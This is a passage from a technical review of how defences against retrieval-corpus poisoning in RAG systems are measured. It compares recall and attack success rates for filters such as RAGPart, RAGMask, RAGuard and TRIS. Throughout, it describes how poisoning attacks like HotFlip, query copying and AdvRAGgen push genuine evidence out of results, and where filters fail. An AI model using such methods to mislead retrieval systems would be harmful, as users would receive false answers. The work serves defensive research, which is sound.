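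There is less direct evidence for Natural Questions. Its annotators saw only one Wikipedia page per question, so they could not label equivalent passages on other pages. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini count the relevant passages in the top five for 50 of the questions. Most had fewer than three, but a few had four, well above the dataset's average of 1.2 gold passages. Fifty questions and one model's judgment are a weak basis for an estimate, but given how the dataset was annotated, we would expect more relevant passages than gold ones.

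#### Better retrievers lose more

Missing labels lower some systems' scores more than others, so they can distort comparisons. *Rank1* (2025) introduced a model that reasons about each passage before scoring it. On a standard test set, the model scored 66.1 on nDCG@10, against 76.2 for RankLlama, an older model of the same size. After the Rank1 team labelled the unlabelled passages in the systems' top tens, Rank1 moved ahead of RankLlama, with 78.6 against 76.9.

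Kochergin and Konovalov found a similar pattern with four retrievers of increasing quality. When the top five results included no gold document, they still contained the answer 28% of the time for the weakest retriever, and 45%, 68% and 72% of the time for the others. In one case, about why glucose meters do not react to other sugars, the retrieved document contained the relevant passage word for word but was labeled as irrelevant in the test set.

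A reader model's answers support these judgments. For three of the four retrievers, the researchers gave the contexts without gold documents to a small model, Qwen3-4B. It answered 62–67% of the questions correctly when the judge had found the context sufficient, and 23–30% when the judge had not. Without any documents it answered 1%, mostly because it followed its instruction to abstain.

#### Two ways to misjudge a defence

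A defence changes which documents the system retrieves, so missing labels can distort its measured cost in either direction. In these two examples, U is a relevant document that nobody has labelled:

| Case | Top five without defence | Top five with defence | Measured Recall@5 | Recall@5 with complete labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost too high | GNNNN | UNNNN | 1 → 0 | 0.5 → 0.5 |
| Cost too low | GUUNN | GNNNN | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0.33 |

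In the first case, the collection has two relevant documents and the defence swaps one for the other. Measured recall falls from 1 to 0, although the system has as much evidence as before. If this happened on 10 of 100 queries, the defence would appear to lower recall by 10 percentage points, although no evidence was lost.

In the second case, there are three relevant documents and the defence removes the two without labels, so measured Recall@k does not fall. This could happen with a filter that removes groups of similar passages, since several genuine passages about the same fact may also form a group. The model can still answer from the labelled document, but it has less evidence to counter any poisoned passage that gets through.

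Recall@k can overstate or understate how much relevant evidence a defence loses, and which error is more likely depends on the defence. If the labelled passages were a random sample of the relevant ones, the errors would tend to cancel out over many queries. In MS MARCO, however, all the labels come from the top ten results of one search engine. A retriever trained on these labels probably favours the same kinds of passage, so a defence that reshuffles its ranking will tend to replace labelled passages with unlabelled ones, and Recall@k will overstate the loss. For a filter that targets near-duplicates, Recall@k is more likely to understate the loss.

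The most direct remedy is to judge every document that appears in the top k either with or without the defence. Language models can make this practical, but not every model is suitable. The two main judges in Kochergin and Konovalov agreed only moderately, and one smaller model accepted 31% of contexts that came from a different conversation. All of the judges were shown the reference answer, which is essential in a poisoning experiment because a judge without it might accept a poisoned passage as evidence.

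#### Systems without gold documents

The operator of a live system usually has no list of gold documents and therefore no denominator for recall. Schwartz and colleagues tested a shortcut in which they judged the top 2*k* documents and used the number of relevant ones as an estimate of the total. When *k* was large compared with the number of relevant documents, the F measure predicted answer quality better with this estimate than with the true total. They suggest that relevant documents close to the query are the most useful.

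Estimating the total number of relevant documents from the top ten results can mislead when comparing defences. Suppose the top five contains two relevant documents and the top ten contains four, for an estimated recall of 0.5. If a filter deletes the two lower-ranked relevant documents, the estimated total falls to two and estimated recall rises to 1.0, even though the top five is no better. Using the undefended system's total for both systems avoids this error.

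### Recall as robustness across users

In *Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation*, Diaz, Ekstrand and Mitra (2023) argue that recall is a form of robustness as well as a measure of utility.

They start from the fact that people with different needs can type the same query. Someone who searches for "salsa" may want a recipe or a dance, so a relevance label shows only that a document could be useful to someone. For a query with *m* relevant documents, they imagine one user for each non-empty subset of those documents, or 2ᵐ − 1 possible users in all. They then judge a ranking by how well it serves the worst-off user, following the philosopher John Rawls's principle of judging a social arrangement by its worst-off members.

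For a broad class of measures that give less credit to lower ranks, the worst-off user is provably the one who wants only the lowest-ranked relevant document. Serving this user well means ranking that document as high as possible. A user who needs every relevant document wants the same thing, so recall, meaning finding everything, and robustness, meaning failing nobody, have the same requirement.

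The proof is convincing, but it concerns the position of the last relevant document, and Recall@*k* measures something else. If each user needs a different one of a query's gold documents, gold hit rate shows whether at least one user finds theirs in the top *k*, and Recall@*k* gives the share of users who do. The worst-off user succeeds only if every gold document is in the top *k*. On the four example lists, these three values are 0.75, 0.44 and 0.25. Two defences with the same mean recall can therefore differ in how often the worst-off user succeeds. For two queries with two gold documents each, recalls of 1 and 0 have the same mean as recalls of 0.5 and 0.5, but only the first defence serves every user of one of the queries.

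A simulation in the same paper supports this. Diaz and colleagues generated 10,000 pairs of random rankings of a million documents. Recall@1000 correctly identified which ranking was better for the worst-off user in only 2.6% of the pairs. That figure exaggerates the problem because relevant documents in a random ranking seldom reach the top 1,000, so most pairs tied. To break such ties, Diaz and colleagues propose comparing the lowest-ranked relevant documents first, then the next-lowest, and so on. On results from real systems, when ties under Recall@1000 were excluded, Recall@1000 agreed with this method more closely than the other standard measures did.

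The argument is weaker for the test sets common in poisoning research. Most MS MARCO queries have one gold document and therefore only one possible user, so the best, average and worst cases are the same. HotpotQA has two gold passages per question, but they are usually two parts of one user's answer, not alternatives for different users. The share of queries with every gold document in the top k is still useful there, because these questions need both passages. Missing labels are another problem, as Diaz and colleagues acknowledge, because the worst-off user may be the one whose document nobody labelled.

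They also distinguish their robustness across users from the stability of a ranking when someone manipulates the documents. Recall@*k* is little help in measuring the second. If an attacker turns GGNNN into GGPPP, recall is still 1 because both gold documents remain in the top five, but most of the documents the model reads are now poisoned.

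## Reading the two measures together

Recall@*k* can fall because an attack pushes genuine evidence out of the top *k*, or because a defence filters it out. A single recall figure doesn't show which. To tell the two causes apart, an experimenter has to run the same queries with and without poisoned documents, and with and without the defence.

### The four retrieval conditions

| Collection | Defence | Retrieval ASR@*k* | Recall@*k* |
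|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Off | Always 0 | Baseline |
| Clean | On | Always 0 | Baseline minus the utility cost |
| Poisoned | Off | Strength of the attack | Baseline minus the evidence that poison displaced |
| Poisoned | On | Attacks that get past the defence | Evidence left for users during an attack |

Recall is informative in all four conditions, but attack success rate is informative only when the collection contains poisoned documents. Without a defence, the difference in recall between the clean and poisoned collections is the loss due to the attack. The utility lost to the defence is the difference in recall with and without it on the clean collection. When the collection is poisoned and the defence is active, recall reflects both effects, because the defence restores some evidence by removing poisoned documents but may also remove gold documents.

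Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, measured all four conditions for three filters, using nDCG@10 instead of recall. One filter removes passages with high perplexity and another removes passages with unusually long embedding vectors. The third, GMTP, hides the words that contribute most to a passage's similarity score and removes the passage if a language model finds those words hard to guess. These are the results for Contriever on HotpotQA, where PoisonedRAG's passages took half of the top ten places:

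| Filter | nDCG@10, clean | nDCG@10, poisoned | Poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.604 | 0.237 | 0% |
| Perplexity | 0.602 | 0.602 | 100% |
| Vector length | 0.383 | 0.383 | 100% |
| GMTP | 0.519 | 0.508 | 98.7% |

If only the poisoned column were available, the vector-length filter would appear to improve the ranking from 0.237 to 0.383. On a clean collection, however, it lowers the score from 0.604 to 0.383, and users would pay that cost even when nobody is attacking. The share of poison removed hardly distinguishes the filters, although their utility costs range from almost nothing to more than a third of the baseline. (The perplexity filter is not the obvious choice either. Against a more fluent attack on MS MARCO, it removed only 2% of the poison.)

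Pathmanathan and colleagues left the opposite gap in their evaluation of RAGPart, measuring gold hit rate only without an attack. Their results show how much RAGPart reduces utility, but not whether gold documents return to the top *k* once the poisoned ones are gone.

### Four outcomes for each query

Averages also leave out how often a query gets both gold and poison. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, injected five documents per query, each containing the whole query, and searched with a hybrid of BM25 and an older embedding method. On NFCorpus, a medical collection, 91.0% of the 323 queries were exposed and 55.1% had a gold document in the top ten. From these two rates alone, the share of queries with gold and no poison could be anything from 0% to 9.0%. The team's full breakdown gives the answer:

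| | Poison in the top ten | No poison in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gold in the top ten | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| No gold in the top ten | 36.5% | 8.4% |

For 9% of queries, the system retrieved no poisoned document, but in nearly all of these cases it retrieved no gold document either. If the two outcomes were independent, about 5% of all queries would have retrieved a gold document without a poisoned one, but only 0.6% did. Avoiding exposure was therefore of little benefit to users here.

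Sung and colleagues call the share of queries that retrieve a gold passage and no poisoned one "safe retrieval reliability". The measure is strict because a model that receives both kinds of passage may still answer correctly.

### How poison displaces evidence

Suppose that poisoned documents occupy *m* of the *k* places and that the collection contains *R* gold documents for the query. At most *k* − *m* gold documents fit in the remaining places, so

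Recall@*k* ≤ min(*R*, *k* − *m*) / *R*

For a HotpotQA question with two gold passages and *k* = 5, recall can still reach 1 when three of the retrieved passages are poisoned. With four poisoned passages, recall is at most 0.5, and with five it is 0. For a question with one gold document, recall can stay at 1 until poisoned passages fill every retrieved position.

We can be more exact if the added documents don't change the scores of the others, as is the case in dense retrieval. The top *k* then consists of the *m* poisoned documents and the *k* − *m* best clean ones, so for each query

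Recall@*k* with poison = Recall@(*k* − *m*) without poison

The attack removes exactly the gold documents that used to rank in the last *m* places, so adding poison can never raise recall.

Sung and colleagues' BM25 results on SciFact, a collection of scientific papers, are a mild case. (The equation applies because they kept BM25's word statistics fixed.) Five poisoned documents reached the top ten for every query, so the attack success rate was 100%. Recall@10 fell only from 0.781 to 0.718, because most of the gold documents had ranked in the top five and so stayed in the top ten. However, nDCG@10 fell from 0.662 to 0.255, because the surviving gold documents had moved down five places.

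#### TRIS

In *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026), the effect depends entirely on *k*. TRIS is a filter that groups the retrieved passages by similarity, keeps the largest group, and then removes passages whose opening words repeat the query. An optional third step asks a language model whether each passage contradicts what it already believes. The team tested 100 Natural Questions queries with five poisoned passages each:

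| Condition | Recall@5 | Recall@50 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, no defence | 0.180 | 0.680 |
| Poisoned, no defence | 0 | 0.680 |
| Poisoned, with TRIS | 0.180 | 0.680 |

The poisoned passages took the top five places, so *k* − *m* was 0 and Recall@5 had to be 0. At *k* = 50, 45 places remained for clean passages, and the unchanged recall implies that no gold passage had ranked between 46 and 50. Although the attack had no effect on Recall@50, the undefended system, which retrieved 50 passages, gave the attacker's answer to 67% of the questions.

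The bound also suggests why TRIS failed when it started from only five passages. The answer-level attack success rate was then 85–93%, compared with 3–4% when the filter started from ten or more. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute this to unreliable clustering of so few passages. But with five poisoned passages at the top, a pool of five contains nothing genuine to keep, and if TRIS rejects every passage, it falls back on the unfiltered list. No filter can restore gold documents missing from its candidates, so the pool has to be larger than the number of poisoned documents in it.

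The defended Recall@50 is harder to believe. TRIS's filters work by discarding passages, yet the paper takes the constant value of 0.680 as confirmation that TRIS only reorders them. In a separate test with reworded poison, the clustering step removed an average of 17 of the 50 passages, about 15 of them clean. Recall@50 could stay the same only if none of the discarded passages were gold, so the figure probably describes the list before filtering. The results also include no test of TRIS on a clean collection, so how much it reduces utility is unknown.

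### What a filter does to both measures

Consider a filter that removes each retrieved poisoned document with probability *t* and each retrieved gold document with probability *f*. Assume for now that these decisions are independent and that the filter leaves the empty places empty. For a query with *m* poisoned documents in the top *k*, the filter removes all of them with probability *t*ᵐ. This gives

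probability that the query stays exposed = 1 − *t*ᵐ

expected recall after filtering = (1 − *f*) × recall before filtering

The first formula gives these rates:

| Poisoned documents retrieved | *t* = 0.90 | *t* = 0.95 | *t* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 3 | 27% | 14% | 3% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% | 5% |

A filter that catches 90% of poisoned documents (*t* = 0.9) leaves 27% of queries exposed when each has three (*m* = 3), because under the standard rule the attack succeeds if even one survives. Losing one gold document costs only that document's share of recall, so the same filter would keep 90% of the recall if it also removed 10% of gold documents (*f* = 0.1). When *m* varies between queries, the overall exposure rate is the average of 1 − *t*ᵐ over all of them.

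#### When decisions are correlated

Poisoned documents written for the same query tend to resemble one another, and a filter may treat them alike. In *GuardRAG*, all the retrieved poisoned documents fell into a single group in 862 of 900 cases. The filter removes whole groups, so it will usually remove all of the poisoned documents or none.

The exposure rate ranges from 1 − *t*, with perfect correlation, to *m*(1 − *t*), when at most one poisoned document per query survives. In the example with three documents, that is 10% to 30%, so the 27% under independence is close to the worst case. A filter that can remove only one document per query does particularly badly, because every query with two or more poisoned documents stays exposed.

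Correlation between removals does not affect expected recall if every gold document has the same chance of removal. It does affect the gold hit rate, because that rate falls only when a query loses all of its retrieved gold documents.

#### Which documents *f* describes

*f* can differ between clean and poisoned collections. On HotpotQA, GuardRAG removed 3.0% of the benign passages during a PoisonedRAG attack, but 11.4% when there was no attack. This makes sense because any group that the filter removes from a clean collection is genuine. Adding paraphrases of correct passages raised the share to 35.6%. Estimating *f* from a poisoned collection would therefore understate the loss of utility.

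An average removal rate over all benign documents can also be misleading. Kim and colleagues report that GMTP wrongly removed about 5% of legitimate documents on clean MS MARCO, but nDCG@10 fell by about a quarter with both retrievers they tested. GMTP seems to have removed relevant documents at a higher rate than others. One likely reason is that they contain rare but important words, such as names, which are hard for a language model to predict. Recall depends on the removal rate for gold documents, so experimenters should report that rate separately.

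#### Refilling the empty places

Many filters replace the documents they remove with the next ones in the ranking. This can bring in gold documents from below the cutoff, so recall may fall by less than the factor 1 − *f*, or even rise. But refilling can also bring in more poisoned documents. If an attacker injects ten documents that all outrank the clean ones, a filter with *t* = 0.9 and no refilling leaves 41% of queries exposed at *k* = 5. With refilling, any of the ten can enter the top five, and the rate rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

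In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, the top-ten results for 200 Natural Questions queries contained 145 poisoned documents before filtering, from an attack triggered by the word "iPhone". The vector-length filter, used with DPR, had a removal rate of −2.8%, so the results contained about 149 afterwards. The filter had mostly removed clean passages, and some of the replacements were poisoned.

A larger candidate pool can still be worthwhile if the filter is good. With three poisoned passages per HotpotQA question, GuardRAG's filtering steps gave 60% answer accuracy from five candidates, and the full system gave 86% from ten. Retrieving ten passages without filtering gave 26%.

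### Degenerate defences

A defence is degenerate if it achieves a low attack rate by retrieving few documents of any kind. The extreme case is a filter that discards every document, but one that discards documents at random is a more useful comparison. Its *t* and *f* are equal, so discarding half of all documents halves recall, and also halves exposure for queries with one poisoned document. To show that it can distinguish poisoned documents from gold ones, a filter must remove the poisoned ones at a higher rate.

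Sung and colleagues tested a filter that comes close to this extreme. It rejects documents that contain too many of the query's words, giving rare words more weight, and replaces them from a pool of 50. Against poison containing four words from the query, a strict threshold cut exposure to 5.3% on SciFact and 0.3% on NFCorpus. On the clean collections, nDCG@10 fell from 0.465 to 0.082 for SciFact and from 0.267 to 0.065 for NFCorpus. The filter blocked the attack by rejecting most documents that matched the query, so it also removed many relevant ones.

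Removing all the poison can still leave users with worse results. When the poisoned documents contained the full query, the most lenient threshold cut exposure on NFCorpus from 91% to zero, but nDCG@10 under attack fell from 0.160 to 0.138. NFCorpus queries contain only about 2.5 usable words on average, so genuine documents often include all of them, and the filter rejects those documents too. On SciFact, where queries are longer, the same threshold raised nDCG@10 under attack from 0.183 to 0.440.

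The same team also tested a reranker that favours varied results. It raised nDCG@10 on poisoned SciFact from 0.183 to 0.234, but every query remained exposed. Judged on ranking quality alone, the reranker would have looked like a partial defence.

The problem also occurs at the answer level. In Bin Munir and colleagues' main comparison, RobustRAG, which combines answers from separate documents, had an attack success rate of 1% on HotpotQA but an accuracy of only 5%. These figures may not be typical of the method. A rerun of the same setting on 30 questions gave an attack success rate of 13% and an accuracy of 53%, and the team could not reconcile the two results.

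### RAGuard: better recall under attack than without one

Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, combine two defences. The first is adversarial training, in which a dense retriever learns to rank genuine passages above false rewrites of them. The second is a filter. A language model answers the question from all five retrieved passages, then answers it again with each passage left out in turn. Each passage gets the score

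*A* = (1 − *s*) + 0.5 · max(0, Δ*H*)

where *s* is the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, and Δ*H* is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is left out. The filter discards the passage with the highest score.

The team tested 1,000 Natural Questions queries. In the results below, 10% and 30% are the shares of records with poisoned passages, and ASR is the team's own attack measure:

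| Collection | Retriever | Filter | Recall@5 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Standard | Off | 0.282 | 0 |
| Clean | Adversarially trained | Off | 0.301 | 0 |
| 10% poisoned | Standard | Off | 0.259 | 0.101 |
| 10% poisoned | Adversarially trained | Off | 0.319 | 0.072 |
| 10% poisoned | Standard | On | 0.259 | 0 |
| 10% poisoned | Adversarially trained | On | 0.314 | 0 |
| 30% poisoned | Adversarially trained | Off | 0.318 | 0.068 |
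| 30% poisoned | Adversarially trained | On | 0.274 | 0 |

At 10% poisoning, the two layers together gave an ASR of zero and a higher recall than the undefended system had on a clean collection.

#### Where the extra recall came from

The attack lowered the standard retriever's recall from 0.282 to 0.259, and adversarial training raised it to 0.319. Undoing the attack's damage can account for at most 0.023 of this 0.060 gain, so at least 0.037 must have another source.

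The most likely source is a better retriever. The standard version learned to separate gold passages from random ones, while the adversarially trained version also learned to separate them from close rewrites, a harder task. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the adversarially trained version may also have partly memorised the gold passages for its training questions. Isolating resistance to poison would require comparing it with a standard retriever trained on equally difficult but harmless examples, using test questions absent from both retrievers' training data.

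The adversarially trained retriever also scored higher on the poisoned collections (0.318–0.327) than on the clean one (0.301). The displacement equation shows that adding documents cannot raise the score. The team replaced clean records with poisoned ones, so the collections probably differed in other ways too. Even the loss of 0.023 is therefore an uncertain estimate of the attack's effect.

The choice of baseline also makes the recall lost to the filter look smaller. The paper describes recall as staying within 0.03 of the clean baseline, which is the standard retriever's 0.282. At 30% poisoning, the filter lowered the adversarially trained retriever's recall from 0.318 to 0.274, a loss of 44 gold passages over 1,000 queries. The extra recall from adversarial training offset most of this loss. Kumar and colleagues did not test the filter on a clean collection, where the passage with the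 most influence on an answer will often be the gold one.

#### What its attack success rate measures

RAGuard's ASR counts an attack as successful only if a poisoned passage ranks above the gold passage and also misleads the model. It can therefore fall because the retriever returns less poison, because the retriever ranks the gold passage above the poison it still returns, or because the poison no longer misleads the model. Only the first would lower the retrieval attack success rate.

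The counts are also small. The team calculated ASR over 69 queries at 10% poisoning, so 0.101 and 0.072 correspond to 7 and 5 successes. At the other three poisoning levels, the adversarially trained retriever did worse, with 3 successes against 2, 9 against 4, and 13 against 10. These results give little evidence that the training reduced the attack's success.

The filter's result is clearer because no attack succeeded in any run, although zero out of 69 is still consistent with a true success rate of a few per cent. The test also suited the filter, which removes one passage per query, because at most one retrieved passage was poisoned. If several passages support the same false answer, removing one changes little, and Kumar and colleagues name this as the filter's main weakness.

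Yin and colleagues had already tested an earlier version of RAGuard against three other attacks, including PoisonedRAG with five passages per query. With this defence, the average answer-level attack success rate was 30–38% across three datasets, compared with 68–88% without a defence. On clean collections, answer quality was almost the same with or without it, which suggests little loss of utility but doesn't show how many gold passages it removed.

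#### BM25's perfect score

Without any defence, BM25 had an ASR of zero at 10% poisoning, but it found the gold passage for only 7% of the questions, with or without poison in the collection. A retriever that misses so many gold passages will probably miss most of their rewrites too.

Kumar and colleagues rightly treat this as a limit of their attack, not as a defence. Their rewrites change the meaning of a passage but keep most of its keywords, so they do little to raise the false version above the true one in BM25's ranking. An attacker can avoid this limit by copying the question into the document, as Sung and colleagues' BM25 results on SciFact show.

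## The cost of two retrieval-stage defences, RAGPart and RAGMask

RAGuard includes a retrained retriever, so it is hard to separate the retrieval accuracy lost to the defence from the accuracy gained through training. RAGPart and RAGMask keep the original retriever and change only how the system scores documents with it, which makes any loss of accuracy from the defence easier to see. Pathmanathan and colleagues, who published both in December 2025, tested them with four dense retrievers on two datasets. In every test, both defences reduced the retrieval attack success rate to 15% or less, but they also lowered the gold hit rate by 9 to 37 percentage points.

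### How RAGPart averages and votes

A piece of a document usually has an embedding close to that of the whole document. Contriever's developers trained it to behave this way, by treating a random excerpt as a match for the document it came from, and Pathmanathan and colleagues found similar behaviour in other dense retrievers. RAGPart uses this property in four steps:

1. It splits each document into *N* fragments and embeds each fragment separately.
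2. It forms every combination of *c* fragments and averages their embeddings. Five fragments taken three at a time give ten averaged embeddings per document.
3. It searches each of the ten sets of averaged embeddings separately, which produces ten top-*k* lists.
4. It counts how many lists each document appears in and returns the *k* documents with the highest counts.

(The paper uses *k* for the number of fragments per combination. Here *k* remains the number of results.)

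Averaging dilutes a planted string that sits in one fragment. When the retriever uses the dot product, the score of an averaged embedding is the average of the fragments' scores:

sim(*q*, average of *e*₁ … *e*_c) = average of sim(*q*, *e*₁) … sim(*q*, *e*_c)

The same arithmetic applies to a gold document whose answer sits in a single sentence. Suppose that three documents have these fragment scores, with *N* = 5 and *c* = 3:

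| Document | Fragment scores | Average of three, with the first fragment | Average of three, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic, with a planted string | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Gold, answer in one sentence | 9, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Related, no answer | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |

Six of the ten combinations include the first fragment. If each list holds one document, the gold document fills those six lists and the related document fills the other four, so the vote returns the gold document. With single fragments (*c* = 1) there are five lists. The poisoned document fills one and the related document fills four, so the gold document is not retrieved. A gold document with one relevant sentence and four unrelated ones would do as badly as the poisoned document at either setting, because RAGPart favours documents that match the query throughout.

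Scoring each document by its best fragment would avoid this problem. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of ways to split documents for search, uses this rule and describes it as widespread. But the rule would be useless as a defence, because an attacker needs only one high-scoring fragment.

Fragments can also lose their context, and Zhou and colleagues warn that very small chunks may not contain enough of it to match a relevant query. One test passage in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025), a study of what dense retrievers rank highly, names the Italian town of Leonessa in one sentence and gives "its population" in the next. If the passage is split between those sentences, the second fragment no longer names the town. Natural Questions passages are about a paragraph long, so a fifth of one may be a single sentence.

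Pathmanathan and colleagues also derive a condition under which the vote excludes poisoned documents. They assume that averaging neutralises a single poisoned fragment in a combination, so they count a combination as poisoned only if it contains two or more. If two of a document's five fragments are poisoned, three of the ten combinations contain both, and the poisoned document cannot win a majority. If three are poisoned, seven combinations contain at least two, and the condition fails.

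The derivation also assumes that all ten lists hold the same documents without an attack. The results on FiQA, a dataset of financial questions, contradict this. The team tried a stricter rule that returns only documents found in every list, or picks at random from all the lists if no document appears in all of them. If the lists agreed, this rule and the vote would return the same documents. But with Contriever, the gold hit rate was 36% with the vote and 19% with the stricter rule.

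### How RAGMask masks and re-ranks

RAGMask works on the search results instead of the whole collection. It first retrieves more documents than the system needs and divides each one into segments of *m* tokens, which are words or parts of words. It then hides one segment at a time and recomputes the document's similarity to the query. RAGMask keeps a segment if

sim(*q*, *d* without the segment) + δ > sim(*q*, *d*)

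and deletes it otherwise. The threshold δ sets how large a fall in similarity the defence tolerates. After checking every segment, RAGMask scores the shortened documents again, re-ranks them and returns the top *k*.

Most of the score of an off-topic document with a planted string comes from that string, so deleting it lowers the document's rank. But a genuine document's score also depends heavily on some of its words, often the ones that make it relevant. For the question "When was Seyhun born?", Fayyaz and colleagues found that retrievers scored a passage that spelled the architect's name exactly as in the question higher than one that had "Houshang Seyhoun". In the higher-scoring passage, the birth date comes straight after the name, so a ten-token mask could cover both. If RAGMask deleted those tokens, the passage would lose its best match with the query and probably the answer too.

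Kim and colleagues point out that the words that most influence the similarity score can be ordinary or essential. Their filter, GMTP, therefore also tests how hard these words are to guess, which RAGMask does not do.

Influence alone is weak evidence of manipulation at later stages too. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) describes TRACE, a detector that looks for words that strongly influence the language model and recur across the retrieved documents. TRACE raised false alarms on 13% of ordinary clean results. On 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, the rate was 39%.

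### Results with four retrievers

Pathmanathan and colleagues picked three random documents for each of 512 queries and altered them to make the retriever return them. They used four attacks. Two are versions of HotFlip, which swaps in tokens that raise the similarity score, either in one block or spread through the document. The third adds the query itself to the document. The fourth, AdvRAGgen, has a language model rewrite the document so that the query blends into it.

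The gold hit rates on clean collections, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | Retriever | No defence | RAGPart, *c* = 1 | RAGPart, *c* = 3 | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Contriever | 78 | 55 | 54 | 69 |
| | ANCE | 55 | 20 | 18 | 35 |
| | Multilingual E5 | 94 | 65 | 76 | 80 |
| | GTE Large | 69 | 32 | 49 | 59 |
| FiQA | Contriever | 58 | 31 | 36 | 41 |
| | ANCE | 33 | 15 | 17 | 20 |
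| | Multilingual E5 | 79 | 53 | 60 | 67 |
| | GTE Large | 64 | 28 | 43 | 47 |

RAGPart used five fragments throughout. The retrieval attack success rates, with the range over the four attacks, were:

| Dataset | Retriever | No defence | RAGPart, *c* = 1 | RAGPart, *c* = 3 | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Contriever | 78–91 | 2–10 | 0–6 | 4–9 |
| | ANCE | 45–79 | 0–6 | 0–3 | 4–8 |
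| | Multilingual E5 | 15–81 | 0–8 | 0–8 | 1–9 |
| | GTE Large | 10–70 | 0–6 | 0–5 | 1–7 |
| FiQA | Contriever | 85–95 | 2–13 | 0–11 | 1–7 |
| | ANCE | 65–86 | 0–6 | 0–4 | 3–5 |
| | Multilingual E5 | 21–95 | 0–15 | 0–14 | 0–7 |
| | GTE Large | 20–83 | 0–8 | 0–6 | 0–5 |

With Contriever on Natural Questions, RAGPart cut HotFlip's success rate from 87% to 0–2%, and RAGMask cut it to 7%. The gold hit rate fell from 78% to 54–55% with RAGPart and to 69% with RAGMask. RAGMask kept more gold documents than RAGPart in all eight rows. The attack success rates under the two defences are too close to rank one above the other. Some of RAGPart's rates in a second table for the same FiQA setting differ from the main results by 3 or 4 points.

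All of these figures depend on *k*, which the paper does not state. It also does not specify whether "Contriever" is the original model or the version fine-tuned on MS MARCO. On Natural Questions, Fayyaz and colleagues measured a Recall@10 of 0.41 for the original and 0.71 for the fine-tuned version. With only 1.2 gold passages per query, a hit rate of 78% is too high for the original at ten results, so the paper's experiments used either the fine-tuned version or a much longer list.

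### Was utility preserved?

With ANCE on Natural Questions, the system found a gold document for 55% of queries without a defence, 35% with RAGMask and 18–20% with RAGPart. Adding RAGPart to that system would lose about two-thirds of the successful searches, although the paper's abstract describes the defences as "preserving utility under benign conditions".

Pathmanathan and colleagues support their description mainly with comparisons. They chose the vote over the stricter rule because it keeps more gold documents, and they present RAGMask as the better option for utility. They also point to the weaknesses of perplexity filters and generation-stage defences. For example, AdvRAGgen's documents had an average perplexity of 74, against 143 for clean ones, so a perplexity filter would be more likely to remove the clean documents. These comparisons are good reasons to prefer RAGPart or RAGMask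 to the alternatives, but they don't show that utility stayed the same.

Missing labels may make the loss of evidence look larger than it is, and the gold hit rate doesn't capture partial losses. The team didn't check for either problem, but it would take a great many unlabelled passages to explain a fall from 55% to 18%.

### The step that costs RAGPart the most

Pathmanathan and colleagues compared RAGPart with a baseline that differs in one step. It joins the text of three fragments before embedding it, whereas RAGPart embeds each fragment separately and then averages. Both take the vote afterwards. Each cell below gives the gold hit rate on FiQA, followed by AdvRAGgen's success rate:

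| Retriever | No defence | Join, then embed | RAGPart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 58 / 94 | 52 / 77 | 36 / 11 |
| ANCE | 33 / 86 | 27 / 58 | 17 / 4 |
| Multilingual E5 | 79 / 95 | 74 / 66 | 60 / 14 |
| GTE Large | 64 / 83 | 52 / 57 | 43 / 6 |

Splitting and voting alone lowered the gold hit rate by 5 to 12 points and left most of the attacks successful. Embedding the fragments separately lowered it by another 9 to 16 points and stopped nearly all of the attacks. For three of the four retrievers, most of RAGPart's loss in hit rate therefore comes from separate embedding, the step that makes the defence effective. This fits the worked example, in which averaging lowers the score of any document with a single strong fragment, whether or not an attacker wrote that fragment.

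Another table in the paper reverses this comparison. It gives the baseline's gold hit rates under majority voting as 35%, 17%, 48% and 34%, and its caption states that RAGPart preserves utility better. In a separate table that reports both rules, those four numbers are the baseline's results under the stricter rule. The paper's main text correctly states that the baseline keeps more gold documents, although it calls the difference slight.

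### Absolute and relative losses

The same results can make a retriever look like the least or the most affected. For RAGPart on FiQA, with three fragments per combination:

| Retriever | Gold hit rate | Loss in percentage points | Share of the original rate lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 58% → 36% | 22 | 38% |
| ANCE | 33% → 17% | 16 | 48% |
| Multilingual E5 | 79% → 60% | 19 | 24% |
| GTE Large | 64% → 43% | 21 | 33% |

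ANCE had the lowest rate to begin with, so it had fewer points to lose. Its loss of 16 points is the smallest in absolute terms but the largest in relative terms, as about half of the queries that used to retrieve a gold document no longer do.

Ranking the retrievers by the relative increase in failures gives yet another order. On Natural Questions, RAGPart raised the share of queries without a gold document from 6% to 24% for Multilingual E5 and from 45% to 82% for ANCE. Failures quadrupled with E5 but less than doubled with ANCE, even though E5 had the smallest loss by both other measures.

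The loss in points is the most useful to an operator because it is the net share of all queries that no longer retrieve a gold document. The relative loss is better for comparing how a defence treats gold documents across retrievers. In the simple filter model of the previous section, the relative loss estimates *f*, the chance that the defence removes a gold document. Publishing the rates with and without the defence lets readers calculate either loss.

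#### What the averages hide

The charts in the main part of the paper average the loss in points over all four retrievers, and the separate results are in an appendix. On Natural Questions, RAGPart's average loss with three fragments was about 25 points, but the individual losses ranged from 18 points with Multilingual E5 to 37 with ANCE. An operator uses one retriever and cannot tell from the average whether its loss would be closer to E5's or ANCE's.

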